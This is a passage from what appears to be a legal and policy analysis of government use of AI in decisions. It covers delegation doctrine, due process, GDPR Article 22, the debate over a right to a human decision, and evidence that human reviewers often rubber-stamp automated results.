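The government could reply that the system has no powers of its own and acts for the Secretary of Labor, who heads OSHA's parent department. Gelblum's *Distinguishing Administrative Delegations from Constitutional Offices* makes a similar argument about career civil servants. In the early United States, deputies acted in an officer's name and did not count as officers themselves. Nineteenth-century statutes let tax collectors appoint deputies but kept the collectors responsible for their deputies' conduct. In the 1920s the Supreme Court said that a deputy was not an officer "in the constitutional sense", even though the job could involve great responsibility and discretion.

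Gelblum does not discuss AI, but the argument could allow AI to do a great deal in an officer's name. The idea resembles the British Carltona principle, but its conditions are firmer. A statute must give the power to an existing office, a properly appointed officer must hold that office, and Congress must have permitted the delegation. Gelblum's longer article, *Offices and Administrative Delegations* (2024), adds that a delegation has no effect once the office is vacant, because the agent has no officer in whose name to act. If the Secretary resigned and nobody validly took over, the OSHA system would have to stop issuing fines under the Secretary's delegation.

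Gelblum's argument also relies on the officer's freedom to take the power back at any time. Software meets this condition, since it has no job protection. But the deputies and clerks in Gelblum's history were all people, and a statute that permits delegation to "officers or employees" does not obviously cover a program. Sales's warning about extending British delegation powers to machines seems to apply equally here. Gelblum's argument is therefore most useful to the government if Congress has clearly authorised the automation. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes a more general requirement that the executive branch obtain congressional approval before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse.

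### An intelligible principle

The nondelegation doctrine limits how Congress may delegate its power to make law. Since *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the test has been whether Congress has given an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is easy to pass. Courts have accepted an instruction to act in the "public interest", and the Supreme Court struck down statutes on this ground only in the 1930s.

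In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that algorithms comfortably pass the intelligible principle test. In their main example, OSHA builds a simulation in which software represents profit-maximising employers. The simulation tests several possible safety rules, predicts how employers would respond to each, and picks the rule that best achieves a goal set by officials. Such a system cannot run unless its goal is stated mathematically. They reason that if "public interest" is intelligible enough to pass the test, a precise and measurable goal must be too.

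Coglianese and Lehr's conclusion is more convincing than this reason for it. Calo and Citron object that an algorithm's objective gives Congress no reason to trust the agency. Another problem is that Congress may not have written the objective. Coglianese and Lehr assume that a Congress that authorised machine learning would state the goal clearly, but in practice an agency or its contractor will often turn a vague statute into a formula. Under the nondelegation doctrine, courts look at the guidance Congress gave, so that formula cannot show that Congress supplied an intelligible principle. The statute may well pass anyway, but it would also have passed if humans had done all the work, so the doctrine does little to forbid AI or to require a human.

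Language models weaken the argument further. Coglianese and Lehr assumed that humans would write the possible rules and that software could not write a complete rule itself. An official can now ask a model to draft a complete rule. The only mathematical objective may then be the one that the developer chose, for different purposes, when training the model.

Froomkin argues in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Structure of the Executive* that the doctrine also serves to protect Congress, by encouraging it to divide regulatory power among specialised agencies that have limited tasks and must follow set procedures. On this account, broad delegations to the President are more dangerous because they let one person's will replace that process. Froomkin wants courts to ask first whether a statute gives power directly to the President and, if it does, to look harder for limits on that power.

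That division of power could remain in law but lose much of its value. If the White House chose one model for every agency and wrote the model's instructions, each agency would keep its own statute, head and procedures, but the agencies would deliberate much less independently. A lecture on the website of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicts that AI will concentrate authority in the White House. Froomkin's proposed test would probably not detect this change, because the statutes would still give the power to agencies.

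### Models that companies own

The private nondelegation doctrine applies when the government gives its powers to private parties. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine's test to two cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers negotiate wage and hour rules for smaller competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Under the resulting test, a private body may help an agency if it functions "subordinately" to the agency and the agency supervises it.

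Coglianese and Lehr give three reasons why courts should be more willing to let the government rely on algorithms than on private companies. Algorithms have no interests of their own, officials can reject their results or switch them off, and they work much like measuring instruments. For the last point, Coglianese and Lehr cite a case about radio station ownership, in which an appeals court let the Federal Communications Commission rely on audience figures from a private company, Arbitron, because the commission still decided which mergers served the public interest.

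These reasons apply to a formula that OSHA writes and owns, but less well to a commercial language model, because the model's owner has its own interests, decides how to train it and may replace it with a new version. Some AI companies also run data centres, where OSHA's rules apply. If one company's model set the fines for a rival operator, the facts would start to resemble *Carter Coal*. The audience figures are also a poor comparison, because Arbitron measured a market and did not decide whether anyone had broken the law.

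The Supreme Court considerably strengthened the government's position in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private non-profit corporation administers a fund that supports affordable telecommunications, and estimates how much telephone companies must pay into it. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the corporation's figures. The Court answered that it was enough if the corporation's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". By that standard, an OSHA official who approved every proposed fine without reading it might satisfy the doctrine.

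However, the FCC's supervision in that case went beyond a signature. The FCC appoints the corporation's board, approves its budget and may revise its projections. No federal agency is likely to have such control over a large AI company. OSHA could get some of the same protection through a contract that fixes the model version, has OSHA test each update before use and lets OSHA withdraw the model. Without these terms, the claim that the company is subordinate would be very weak.

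Fines that take effect before any official approves them are riskier still. Appeals courts disagree about whether a private authority may enforce doping and safety rules in horse racing. The Fifth Circuit found a constitutional defect because penalties could take effect before the Federal Trade Commission could review them. The Sixth Circuit thought that this later review, together with the commission's power to make stricter rules for the authority, was enough. Petitions to the Supreme Court were pending in September 2026. The automatic OSHA fine looks more like the arrangement that the Fifth Circuit rejected. But this doctrine would apply only if a court accepted that the model's owner was exercising power, and the court might instead see the model as OSHA's own tool.

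### Notice and a hearing

The Due Process Clauses require fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property, which can include a welfare benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must be able to appear in person before the official who decides whether to end their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits after a review on paper, with no prior hearing. Under the *Mathews* test, courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government.

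Coglianese and Lehr think that accurate automated systems would usually do well under *Mathews*, because such systems cost little to run and may make few mistakes. They accept that *Goldberg* might still rule out automated decisions on state welfare benefits. Nevada's plan to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits would at least keep an official in the process.

Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that the *Mathews* test works badly for decisions made by computer. Suppose an expert would charge $200,000 to find a fault in benefits software, and the claimant stands to lose $3,000. The cost seems out of proportion to the claim. But if the same fault affects 5,000 people, $15 million is at stake, and a court that considers one claimant at a time will not take that total into account.

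Citron also points out that American law has separate procedures for making general rules and for deciding individual cases, and that automated systems do both without following either set of procedures. Programmers change a rule when they turn it into code, as happened in Colorado's benefits system, but the public gets no chance to comment. A claimant who asks for a hearing may face an official who assumes the computer is right. Some systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind each result. Citron's proposed remedies include better notice, stronger protections at hearings and systematic quality control.

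Courts have since required some of these things without insisting on a human decision. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho held that an unreliable formula for setting disabled people's care budgets violated due process, and required the state to fix it and test it regularly. In 2017 a federal court in Texas let Houston's teachers pursue a due process claim because they could not check the secret formula that rated their work. Wisconsin's Supreme Court came closer to requiring a human decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it allowed a judge to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing an offender, provided the score did not determine the sentence.

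The roofing company could use the Idaho and Texas cases to demand an explanation it can check. It would have a harder time arguing that due process entitles it to a human decision-maker, particularly if it can appeal to one before it has to pay.

### Rules that AI helps to write

Federal agencies have also begun to use AI to make general rules. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry 2026), a paper for the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes the Transportation Department's plan to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted drafts to reach the White House's regulatory review office within 30 days, and remarked, "We don't even need a very good rule". One employee expected the staff who write rules to be left with proofreading. The Education Department appears to have used AI to review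 and answer public comments, and a student advocacy organisation sued in October 2025 to find out how extensively it had done so.

No one has proposed in either case that the AI system issue the rule. The department head or an official with delegated authority still signs it, and Gelblum notes that this official is often a career civil servant. Coglianese and Lehr take the need for this signature to mean that humans keep ultimate control, which is true in law. In practice, department heads have long signed rules they had not read closely, but someone on the staff could usually explain why each provision was there. If staff only proofread the rule, there may be no one who can, and the signature would then be much weaker evidence of human control.

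The stricter controls on AI rulemaking are statutory. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, agencies must normally publish proposed rules for comment, and courts can set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Skerry cites lawyers at Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, who think courts could plausibly read the Act as requiring substantive human involvement. Public Citizen opposes all use of AI in rulemaking. Even if the Act does require human involvement, Congress could change it, which it could not do with a constitutional rule.

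### The cancelled humanities grants

The most important ruling so far concerns grants. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 awards from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million, which two DOGE staff members had chosen with ChatGPT's help. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher 2026) quotes their question about each project: "Does the following relate at all to DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion]?" ChatGPT flagged discussions about the service of Chinese American veterans, but not a reading project for veterans in West Texas.

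On 7 May 2026, a federal court in New York ruled for the grant recipients in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, holding that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection (McMahon, 2026). The judge refused to let the government blame ChatGPT, because AI output is not "the act of some independent, intervening actor". Under this rule of attribution, an AI system's classifications constitutionally count as the government's own when officials adopt them, so officials cannot use software to escape responsibility.

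McMahon also held that DOGE's staff had no legal power to decide. Congress gave authority over grants to the endowment's chairperson, who is appointed by the President with the Senate's consent and advised by a council of experts. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), the acting chair formally cancelled the grants, relying on what subordinates told him. McMahon found that his approval did not make the decision lawful, because DOGE officials had exercised "decisive authority" over which grants to end.

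McMahon's ruling is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's remark in *Consumers' Research* that an agency's approval is enough, no matter how freely the agency gives it. The cases differ because the FCC had set up and supervised its adviser, whereas DOGE's staff displaced the person Congress had chosen. An agency head who asks an AI system for recommendations and then approves them all falls somewhere between the two. Under *Consumers' Research* that approval might be sufficient, but under McMahon's approach a court would ask who really decided. Her approach is better suited to AI, but the question is much harder to answer, and a district court's ruling does not bind other courts.

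The people who displaced the chair were human, so McMahon did not need to decide whether an AI system can unlawfully take over an official's power. She also left open whether cancelling grants in bulk without considering each one was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. Ascher sensibly concludes that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the results, but the ruling does not require this.

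If the roofing company sued, OSHA could not deny responsibility for the fine and would have to show that a statute allowed it to impose fines this way. No court appears to have decided whether an AI system can exercise significant authority in an officer's name, whether a supplier's control over a model makes it a private delegate, or whether due process ever guarantees a human decision. Winning on the appointments argument might not help the company much, because the usual remedy in an enforcement case is a new proceeding before a properly appointed official, who could look at the same photographs and impose the same fine.

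## Should individuals have a right to a human decision?

For most routine decisions, there is little reason to let people insist that a human decide from the start. There is a much stronger case for letting them ask a human to review an unfavourable result, with the power to change it. The main existing right, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), appears to give people a human decision from the start but often gives them only a review afterwards.

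### What Article 22 guarantees

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It applies to companies as well as public authorities, though the GDPR does not cover criminal investigations.

An organisation may still leave such a decision to a machine if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people. Article 22 does not list these measures, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted them to include the same three rights.

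Public authorities mostly use the exception for decisions authorised by law, since a tax office, for example, has no contract with taxpayers and does not ask for their consent. A parliament can therefore replace the right to a human decision with a right to human review afterwards, much as France did in 2018.

### Scores and explanations

Article 22 was unclear about cases in which one organisation calculates a score and another uses it. A German bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked how the score worked, SCHUFA disclosed only its general method and argued that the bank had made the decision.

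In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid the rules by saying that the lender made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person affected objects.

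The same reasoning seems to apply to a benefits office that buys fraud scores from a contractor. If officers nearly always follow the scores, the contractor may be making automated decisions under the GDPR, even though administrative law attributes each refusal to the officer who signed it.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an organisation must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not. For example, the credit agency could say that it would have approved someone with the same record who had lived longer at one address.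 If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. Without such an explanation, people who ask for human intervention would have little idea what to contest.

### Narrowing the right

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

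The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop it. The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a later compromise that also keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use, since a company would not have to show that only a machine could make the decision. That would matter to lenders and insurers but much less to public authorities, which seldom rely on contracts.

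The governments agreed their final position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council will now enter three-way talks (trilogue) with the Parliament and the Commission. So the wording of Article 22 could still change.

Britain went much further in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced most of the prohibition with a right to challenge automated decisions. The old prohibition survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Data protection law would therefore let a council automate a housing benefit refusal that depended on the tenant's income. If the refusal depended on her disability, the council would need either her explicit consent or both a law that authorised the automation and a substantial public interest.

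The British reform shifts much of the effort to the person affected. A prohibition protects a tenant even if she has never heard of it, but a right to challenge helps her only if she reads the letter, suspects a mistake and writes back.

### Huq's case against the right

The American law professor Aziz Huq makes the most thorough argument against such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He considers high-volume state decisions, such as those on welfare and bail, where past data allow a machine to make useful predictions. He takes the right to mean human judgement after the machine has classified the person, since humans design all such systems and are therefore always involved at some stage.

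His main test case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story the data scientist Cathy O'Neil told. An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she lost federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq first argues that if machines make fewer mistakes than officials, returning the work to officials will produce more cases like Taylor's. He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which relying on machine predictions could have cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20 to 10 per cent. He acknowledges that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict individual violence.

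Some people affected by a decision value taking part in it even if their participation doesn't change the result. Huq replies that a hearing can be humiliating, because a claimant has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who may simply dislike her, and that a machine would spare her this humiliation.

More practically, Taylor had information that the database lacked. Huq answers that reviewers cannot easily tell honest claimants from dishonest ones, so they will grant some claims that the machine rightly refused. Wealth and education may also affect who appeals. He adds that in several studies human overrides made predictions less accurate. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences almost doubled in some places.

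Suppose software refuses 1,000 housing claims, 50 of them wrongly. On appeal, human reviewers correct 25 of those errors but also grant 40 claims that the software had rightly refused. The number of wrong results rises from 50 to 65, which supports Huq. But if wrongly refusing someone a home is twice as bad as wrongly granting one, the total harm falls from 100 units to 90. Deciding whether review is worthwhile therefore requires judging how bad each kind of error is, as well as counting errors.

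Huq's third set of arguments concerns whether the state acts wrongly when it acts without reasons or judges people by statistics about others. He points out that officials often give no reasons, for example when police stop someone in the street, and that designers build reasons into a system in advance. He accepts that general statistics can be a poor basis for blame. If 90 per cent of a bus's passengers have not paid, an inspector who fines one without checking her ticket will probably be right. But the fine gives her no incentive to pay, since she would have been fined even if she had paid. Most government systems, however, predict what people will do rather than assign blame for what they have done.

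Finally, Huq considers whether human decisions might benefit society as a whole by slowing the state down, letting the law develop, or limiting the power of organisations that hold large amounts of data. He thinks other measures, such as audits, would achieve these aims more reliably than scattered individuals exercising a right.

He would not have machines make decisions when there is too little data, or decisions with an ethical component, which he thought machines could not handle for the foreseeable future. Language models have made the second exclusion look much weaker, just as they have weakened the objection that software is too rigid for unusual cases.

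### A well-calibrated machine

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a score is calibrated if its predictions match the observed frequencies. If a calibrated score rates 1,000 benefit claims as each having a 20 per cent risk of overpayment, about 200 should be overpaid.

A calibrated system can still treat groups very differently. Suppose every claim scores either 60 or 20 per cent, and the office flags those that score 60. Of these claims, 1,000 come from people with irregular earnings and 1,000 from people with steady pensions.

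| | Irregular earnings | Steady pensions |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 60% and flagged | 500 claims, 300 overpaid | 100 claims, 60 overpaid |
| Scored 20% and not flagged | 500 claims, 100 overpaid | 900 claims, 180 overpaid |
| All correct claims | 600 | 760 |
| Correct claims that the office flags | 200 (33%) | 40 (5%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated for both groups, yet a person with irregular earnings and a correct claim is about six times as likely to be investigated as someone in the other group with a correct claim. Equalising these rates would make the scores less well calibrated. Huq notes that such conflicts between measures of error are almost inevitable, and human decisions have the same problem.

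A score can also be well calibrated without being useful. If the office gave all 2,000 claims the average risk of 32 per cent, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell one claim from another.

Huq uses "well calibrated" more loosely than statisticians do. He applies it to a system that does not rely on flawed training data and that meets common industry standards. He also wants the system to respect due process, privacy and equality, but leaves the details for later work. Industry standards are a weak test if the whole industry performs badly, and Huq regards many of the tools that governments use as highly flawed.

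### Better decisions and rights to automation

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese takes Huq to be asking for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. On this view, officials should compare how well the alternatives work in practice. This is sensible advice for a government choosing a system, but it is hard to turn into an individual right. Requesting human review takes a single letter, whereas showing that another process would make fewer mistakes requires test results that only the authority holds. The "right to a better decision" is probably best understood as a duty on authorities to test their systems, enforced by a regulator or auditor.

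In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) proposes a right to demand AI where it outperforms humans, and would sometimes prohibit human intervention. She criticizes lawmakers for judging AI by its failures without asking how often humans fail. She would compare humans and AI on current performance, access, opacity, how easily people can trace failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. One precedent is in aviation, where aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if they are on autopilot.

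Her best example for public administration is the clearing of criminal records. Many Americans are eligible to have a record cleared but must apply, and the legal scholar Colleen Chien has argued that the state should clear these records automatically instead. Automatic clearing does not conflict with a right to human review, because few people would appeal against a cleared record. A government could grant requests automatically and still let anyone it refuses ask for a human decision.

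Lobel's argument is less convincing for criminal risk scores. She says they reduce overall racial bias, but as the benefits example shows, a system can do well on one measure of fairness and badly on another. People also find it much harder to agree on what counts as a fair sentence than on what counts as a safe flight.

### Someone with the power to change the result

Huq counts errors across a whole population, but Catherine Taylor also had an individual complaint. An audit might find that a system wrongly refuses 2 per cent of applicants but not identify who they are. Huq replies that a mistake is not in itself a legal or moral wrong, since even criminal courts accept some wrongful convictions. That is true of the original decision, but criminal courts also hear appeals, and an authority that refuses to look at evidence of a particular mistake is harder to excuse.

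Individual challenges can also improve the system, and Huq accepts that they may help to diagnose wider faults. But they are not enough by themselves. In Robodebt, tribunals cancelled individual debts while the department kept raising new ones. An authority should therefore have to trace a proven error to its cause and look for similar errors.

The better argument for having a human hear challenges to automated decisions is that someone must have the authority to overrule the system and must answer for ignoring good evidence. The ability to find errors is a weaker argument, because a language model might well detect that a database had confused two people with the same name, perhaps faster than an official would. The need for accountability is a reason to have a person at the end of the process, where there are fewer cases, but it does not require one at the start.

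Huq discusses a deeper argument for participation from the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law's claim to citizens' allegiance depends on treating them as morally responsible equals who take part in decisions about them. Huq does not find this compelling but concedes that he may lack a complete response. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests a more practical reason, which is that people who are heard by an official are more willing to obey the law afterwards. Other researchers have since challenged the evidence.

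Huq also rejects mercy as a basis for the right, because mercy is discretionary and so nobody is entitled to it. But people can have a right to ask for something without having a right to receive it. Prisoners, for instance, may petition for a pardon that nobody owes them.

Suppose a benefit rule requires claimants to report new earnings within 30 days, and a man misses the deadline because he is in a coma. Huq correctly points out that if the law lists the only facts that count, a human reviewer cannot consider the coma either. A right to a human decision can help correct factual mistakes under any rule, but it can help in unforeseen cases only if the legislature has given the reviewer some discretion.

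### Who will still be able to reach a human?

Without a legal right to a human decision, access to humans may depend on money and connections. In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque uses the title phrase to mean an unearned ability to avoid AI and receive personal treatment from humans. In child welfare, one of her examples, predictive systems can flag poor families when they seek publicly funded mental health care, while richer families who pay a private therapist for the same condition do not appear in the data. She also compares people who fight a legal case with cheap software to those who can afford a lawyer.

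Lévesque does not assume that human decisions are always better than automated ones. Automated border gates, for example, were once a privilege reserved for frequent travellers. In her account, powerful people can opt into systems that help them and out of those that harm them, while other people can do neither.

One reason for a universal right does not depend on humans being more accurate. Officials, judges and the wealthy would have more reason to make sure a system worked if they could not avoid it. But a right that people must claim could reproduce the same inequality. Huq expects wealthier and better-informed people to appeal more often. A government could reduce the problem by automatically sending certain refusals to a human and paying for people to get advice on the rest. Lévesque herself thinks legal measures will not be enough.

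### The trouble with mixing humans and machines

Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, warns that a human review stage may not achieve the ideal of combining the consistency of software with human flexibility. She discusses American courts, where AI might assist a judge or decide minor cases subject to a human appeal. She worries that people will trust the system too much or too little, and that a badly designed interface will make either problem worse.

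A judge might see software recommend an award of $4,000 before she reads the file. If she gives the number too much weight, the litigant loses her fresh view of the case. If she distrusts all such recommendations and a colleague follows them, similar cases will end differently, and the court loses the consistency it bought the software to get. Decisions could then be both rigid and arbitrary, because some judges would defer to the software and others would disregard it.

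Crootof's other concern is "technological-legal lock-in". Judges in common-law countries develop the law by applying old rules to new cases. Once programmers have turned a rule into code, a judge's reasoning alone can't change it, so the rule may outlast the social attitudes behind it. The danger remains even if every litigant can appeal, because few may do so and the appeal judge may see only unusual cases. Language models make rules easier to rewrite than Crootof could have expected in 2019, but a court would still need someone to notice that a rule had become outdated.

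Her argument suggests that reviewers should have real authority and, where possible, form a view before they see the machine's answer. It is also a reason against involving a human in every case merely to reassure the public, but it does not show that human review is useless.

### What people prefer

The older evidence mostly shows a preference for humans, sometimes even when the results are considerably worse. Huq describes how, in 2018, pressure from residents led Flint, Michigan, to drop an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and return to human judgement. The city then found far fewer of them. Lobel cites experiments in which patients gave up better health care to have a human decision-maker.

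The preference may depend on how an authority uses the machine. Crootof reports a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. But the source of the data mattered far more than the involvement of AI, and either notifying people or adding human oversight removed the loss of legitimacy. People in the study seemed to want some protection against the machine more than a human to do all the work. This is slightly worrying because an authority might win public trust by adding a reviewer who changes nothing.

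Coglianese expects preferences to shift and thinks people may eventually demand machine decisions. He points to eBay's automated system for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who used it are apparently more likely to return to the site than those who never had a dispute. He also thinks many people would prefer a machine to an official who gives them little attention or keeps them waiting for years. Huq suggests that treatment that seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to the next generation.

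There is little evidence for these predictions. The studies of patients and of legal legitimacy measured opinion at a single time, so they cannot show a trend. A dispute over a parcel is also a poor guide to how someone would feel about losing a home. Even if most people came to prefer machines, the people who most needed a human would still be the minority whose cases the machine got wrong.

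## Do human reviewers decide, or only sign?

In high-volume public work, human reviewers often do little more than sign. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Polish job centres, where counsellors changed fewer than six results in every thousand. Specialists who check familiar work seem to do better, at least in experiments. But even a reviewer who does decide can make results worse, and the risk grows as the system becomes more accurate.

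### Forty-one policies

Earlier writers had warned that a person added to an automated process might only rubber-stamp its results. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed the evidence on whether people can do more than that. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools, and sorted them by the kind of human oversight they call for.

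| What the policy does | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can escape the rule by adding a person who does nothing |
| Emphasises human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People tend to overrule algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients do not work well |

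Those ingredients are that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. American judges are already free to disagree with risk scores. Studies in several places found that judges often used this freedom to detain defendants whom the tool would have released, and that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining how a system reached its result does not reliably help either, and in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

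The evidence about judges is less damning than it looks, because a departure from the tool's advice is not necessarily a mistake. A judge who detains someone against that advice may know of a threat to a witness that the tool ignores. The racial disparity is much harder to excuse. People can sometimes correct a tool's errors. Green briefly mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes.

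Green also argues that oversight policies shield agencies and vendors from blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief insisted that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more careful. But they had not chosen the system, and they were disciplined while the people who chose it were not.

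### Six changes in a thousand

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, roughly a third of the total, usually got almost none. The program scored 24 items, eight from existing records and 16 that a counsellor entered after an interview. The counsellor could then accept the profile or change it.

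*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites labour ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases. They evidently knew they could, since 49.3 per cent had done it at least once.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 results and 50 of them are wrong. At the Polish rate, reviewers would change about 6. Even if all 6 changes corrected errors, 44 errors would remain. If 4 corrected errors and 2 made correct results wrong, there would be 48.

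The figure of 50 is an assumption. It is unclear how many Polish profiles were wrong, partly because the legislation did not set out how to assign a profile. If only six in a thousand had been wrong, an override rate of 0.58 per cent could have been ideal. A low override rate is a reason to look more closely at how reviewers work, but it does not by itself prove rubber-stamping.

In Poland, rubber-stamping seems likely. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

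Yet the counsellors had a great deal of influence over the program's result, because they chose how to put each question and which of the listed answers best matched the reply. The list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem was having no address, and a lack of job-seeking skills for those with poor hygiene. Another tactic was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

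So the counsellors made real decisions, but mostly while filling in the form. The unemployed person could not see the answers and had no right of appeal. The override rate captured none of this, and a rule requiring a human to review the final profile would not have covered it.

### A pupil with no marks

In France, the rules on fully automated decisions do not apply if a human has really intervened. The Défenseur des droits, the country's ombudsman, argues in *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024) that pressing a "validate" button without checking anything does not count as intervening.

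One of the ombudsman's cases concerned Affelnet, the system that assigns pupils to upper secondary schools. In 2021 a girl failed to get a place at any of the schools she had chosen. Her parents were surprised, given her results, and asked for the data behind the decision. Her file showed a score of 0.000 for her school marks. An education official was supposed to make the decision with the help of a committee. The regional education authority replied that a zero could mean an exemption or an absence, but gave the ombudsman no evidence that the committee had considered her case.

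Spotting this error took no expertise. Anyone who read the file would probably have asked about the zero, so it seems nobody read it. The Défenseur des droits suspects that Affelnet decides many other cases without human involvement, but a single complaint cannot show how many.

The Constitutional Council upheld the university admissions rules partly because a committee must assess the merits of every application, but the number of applications raises doubts about whether committees can do this. In 2018 the law degree at Paris I received 14,777 applications, and committees have about a month to rank candidates. A committee that sat for eight hours on each of 22 working days would have had 43 seconds per file. Ten members working separately could have spent about seven minutes on each file, but then no one would have compared all the candidates.

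### Five minutes in Nevada

Nevada planned to use Google's AI to cut the time needed for a ruling on an unemployment benefit appeal from three hours to five minutes. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, the five minutes covered only the time the AI needed to produce a ruling, not the time an employee then needed to check it.

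An official quoted in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) estimated that this check would take three to five minutes. By early 2026 the department expected it to take 10 to 30 minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. NASCIO's *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes "transformational" results and a cut in response time of up to 75 per cent, but months later the department was still weeks away from using the tool on new appeals.

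The referee conducts the hearing and so already knows the case, which is a large advantage over the Polish counsellors and the French committees. Five minutes might be enough to check a simple ruling while the hearing is still fresh, but not to reread a transcript.

The contract requires nine out of ten of the tool's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers, which would allow 100 wrong drafts in 1,000 appeals. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents, though the department's director said both problems had been fixed. A referee who knows the law may well notice a wrong citation, but an overlooked document is harder to catch because nothing in the draft would show that it was missing. None of the figures measures how often a referee would change a draft.

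### What experiments have found

The experimental evidence is more mixed than Green's account. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second, so the experiment found no general automation bias.

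In their next experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found "selective adherence". Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether an algorithm or a human had made it. The pattern did not appear in a third experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert.

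Because this design compares deference to an algorithm with deference to an expert, officials who deferred equally to both would show no automation bias in this sense, though they might still be rubber-stamping the advice.

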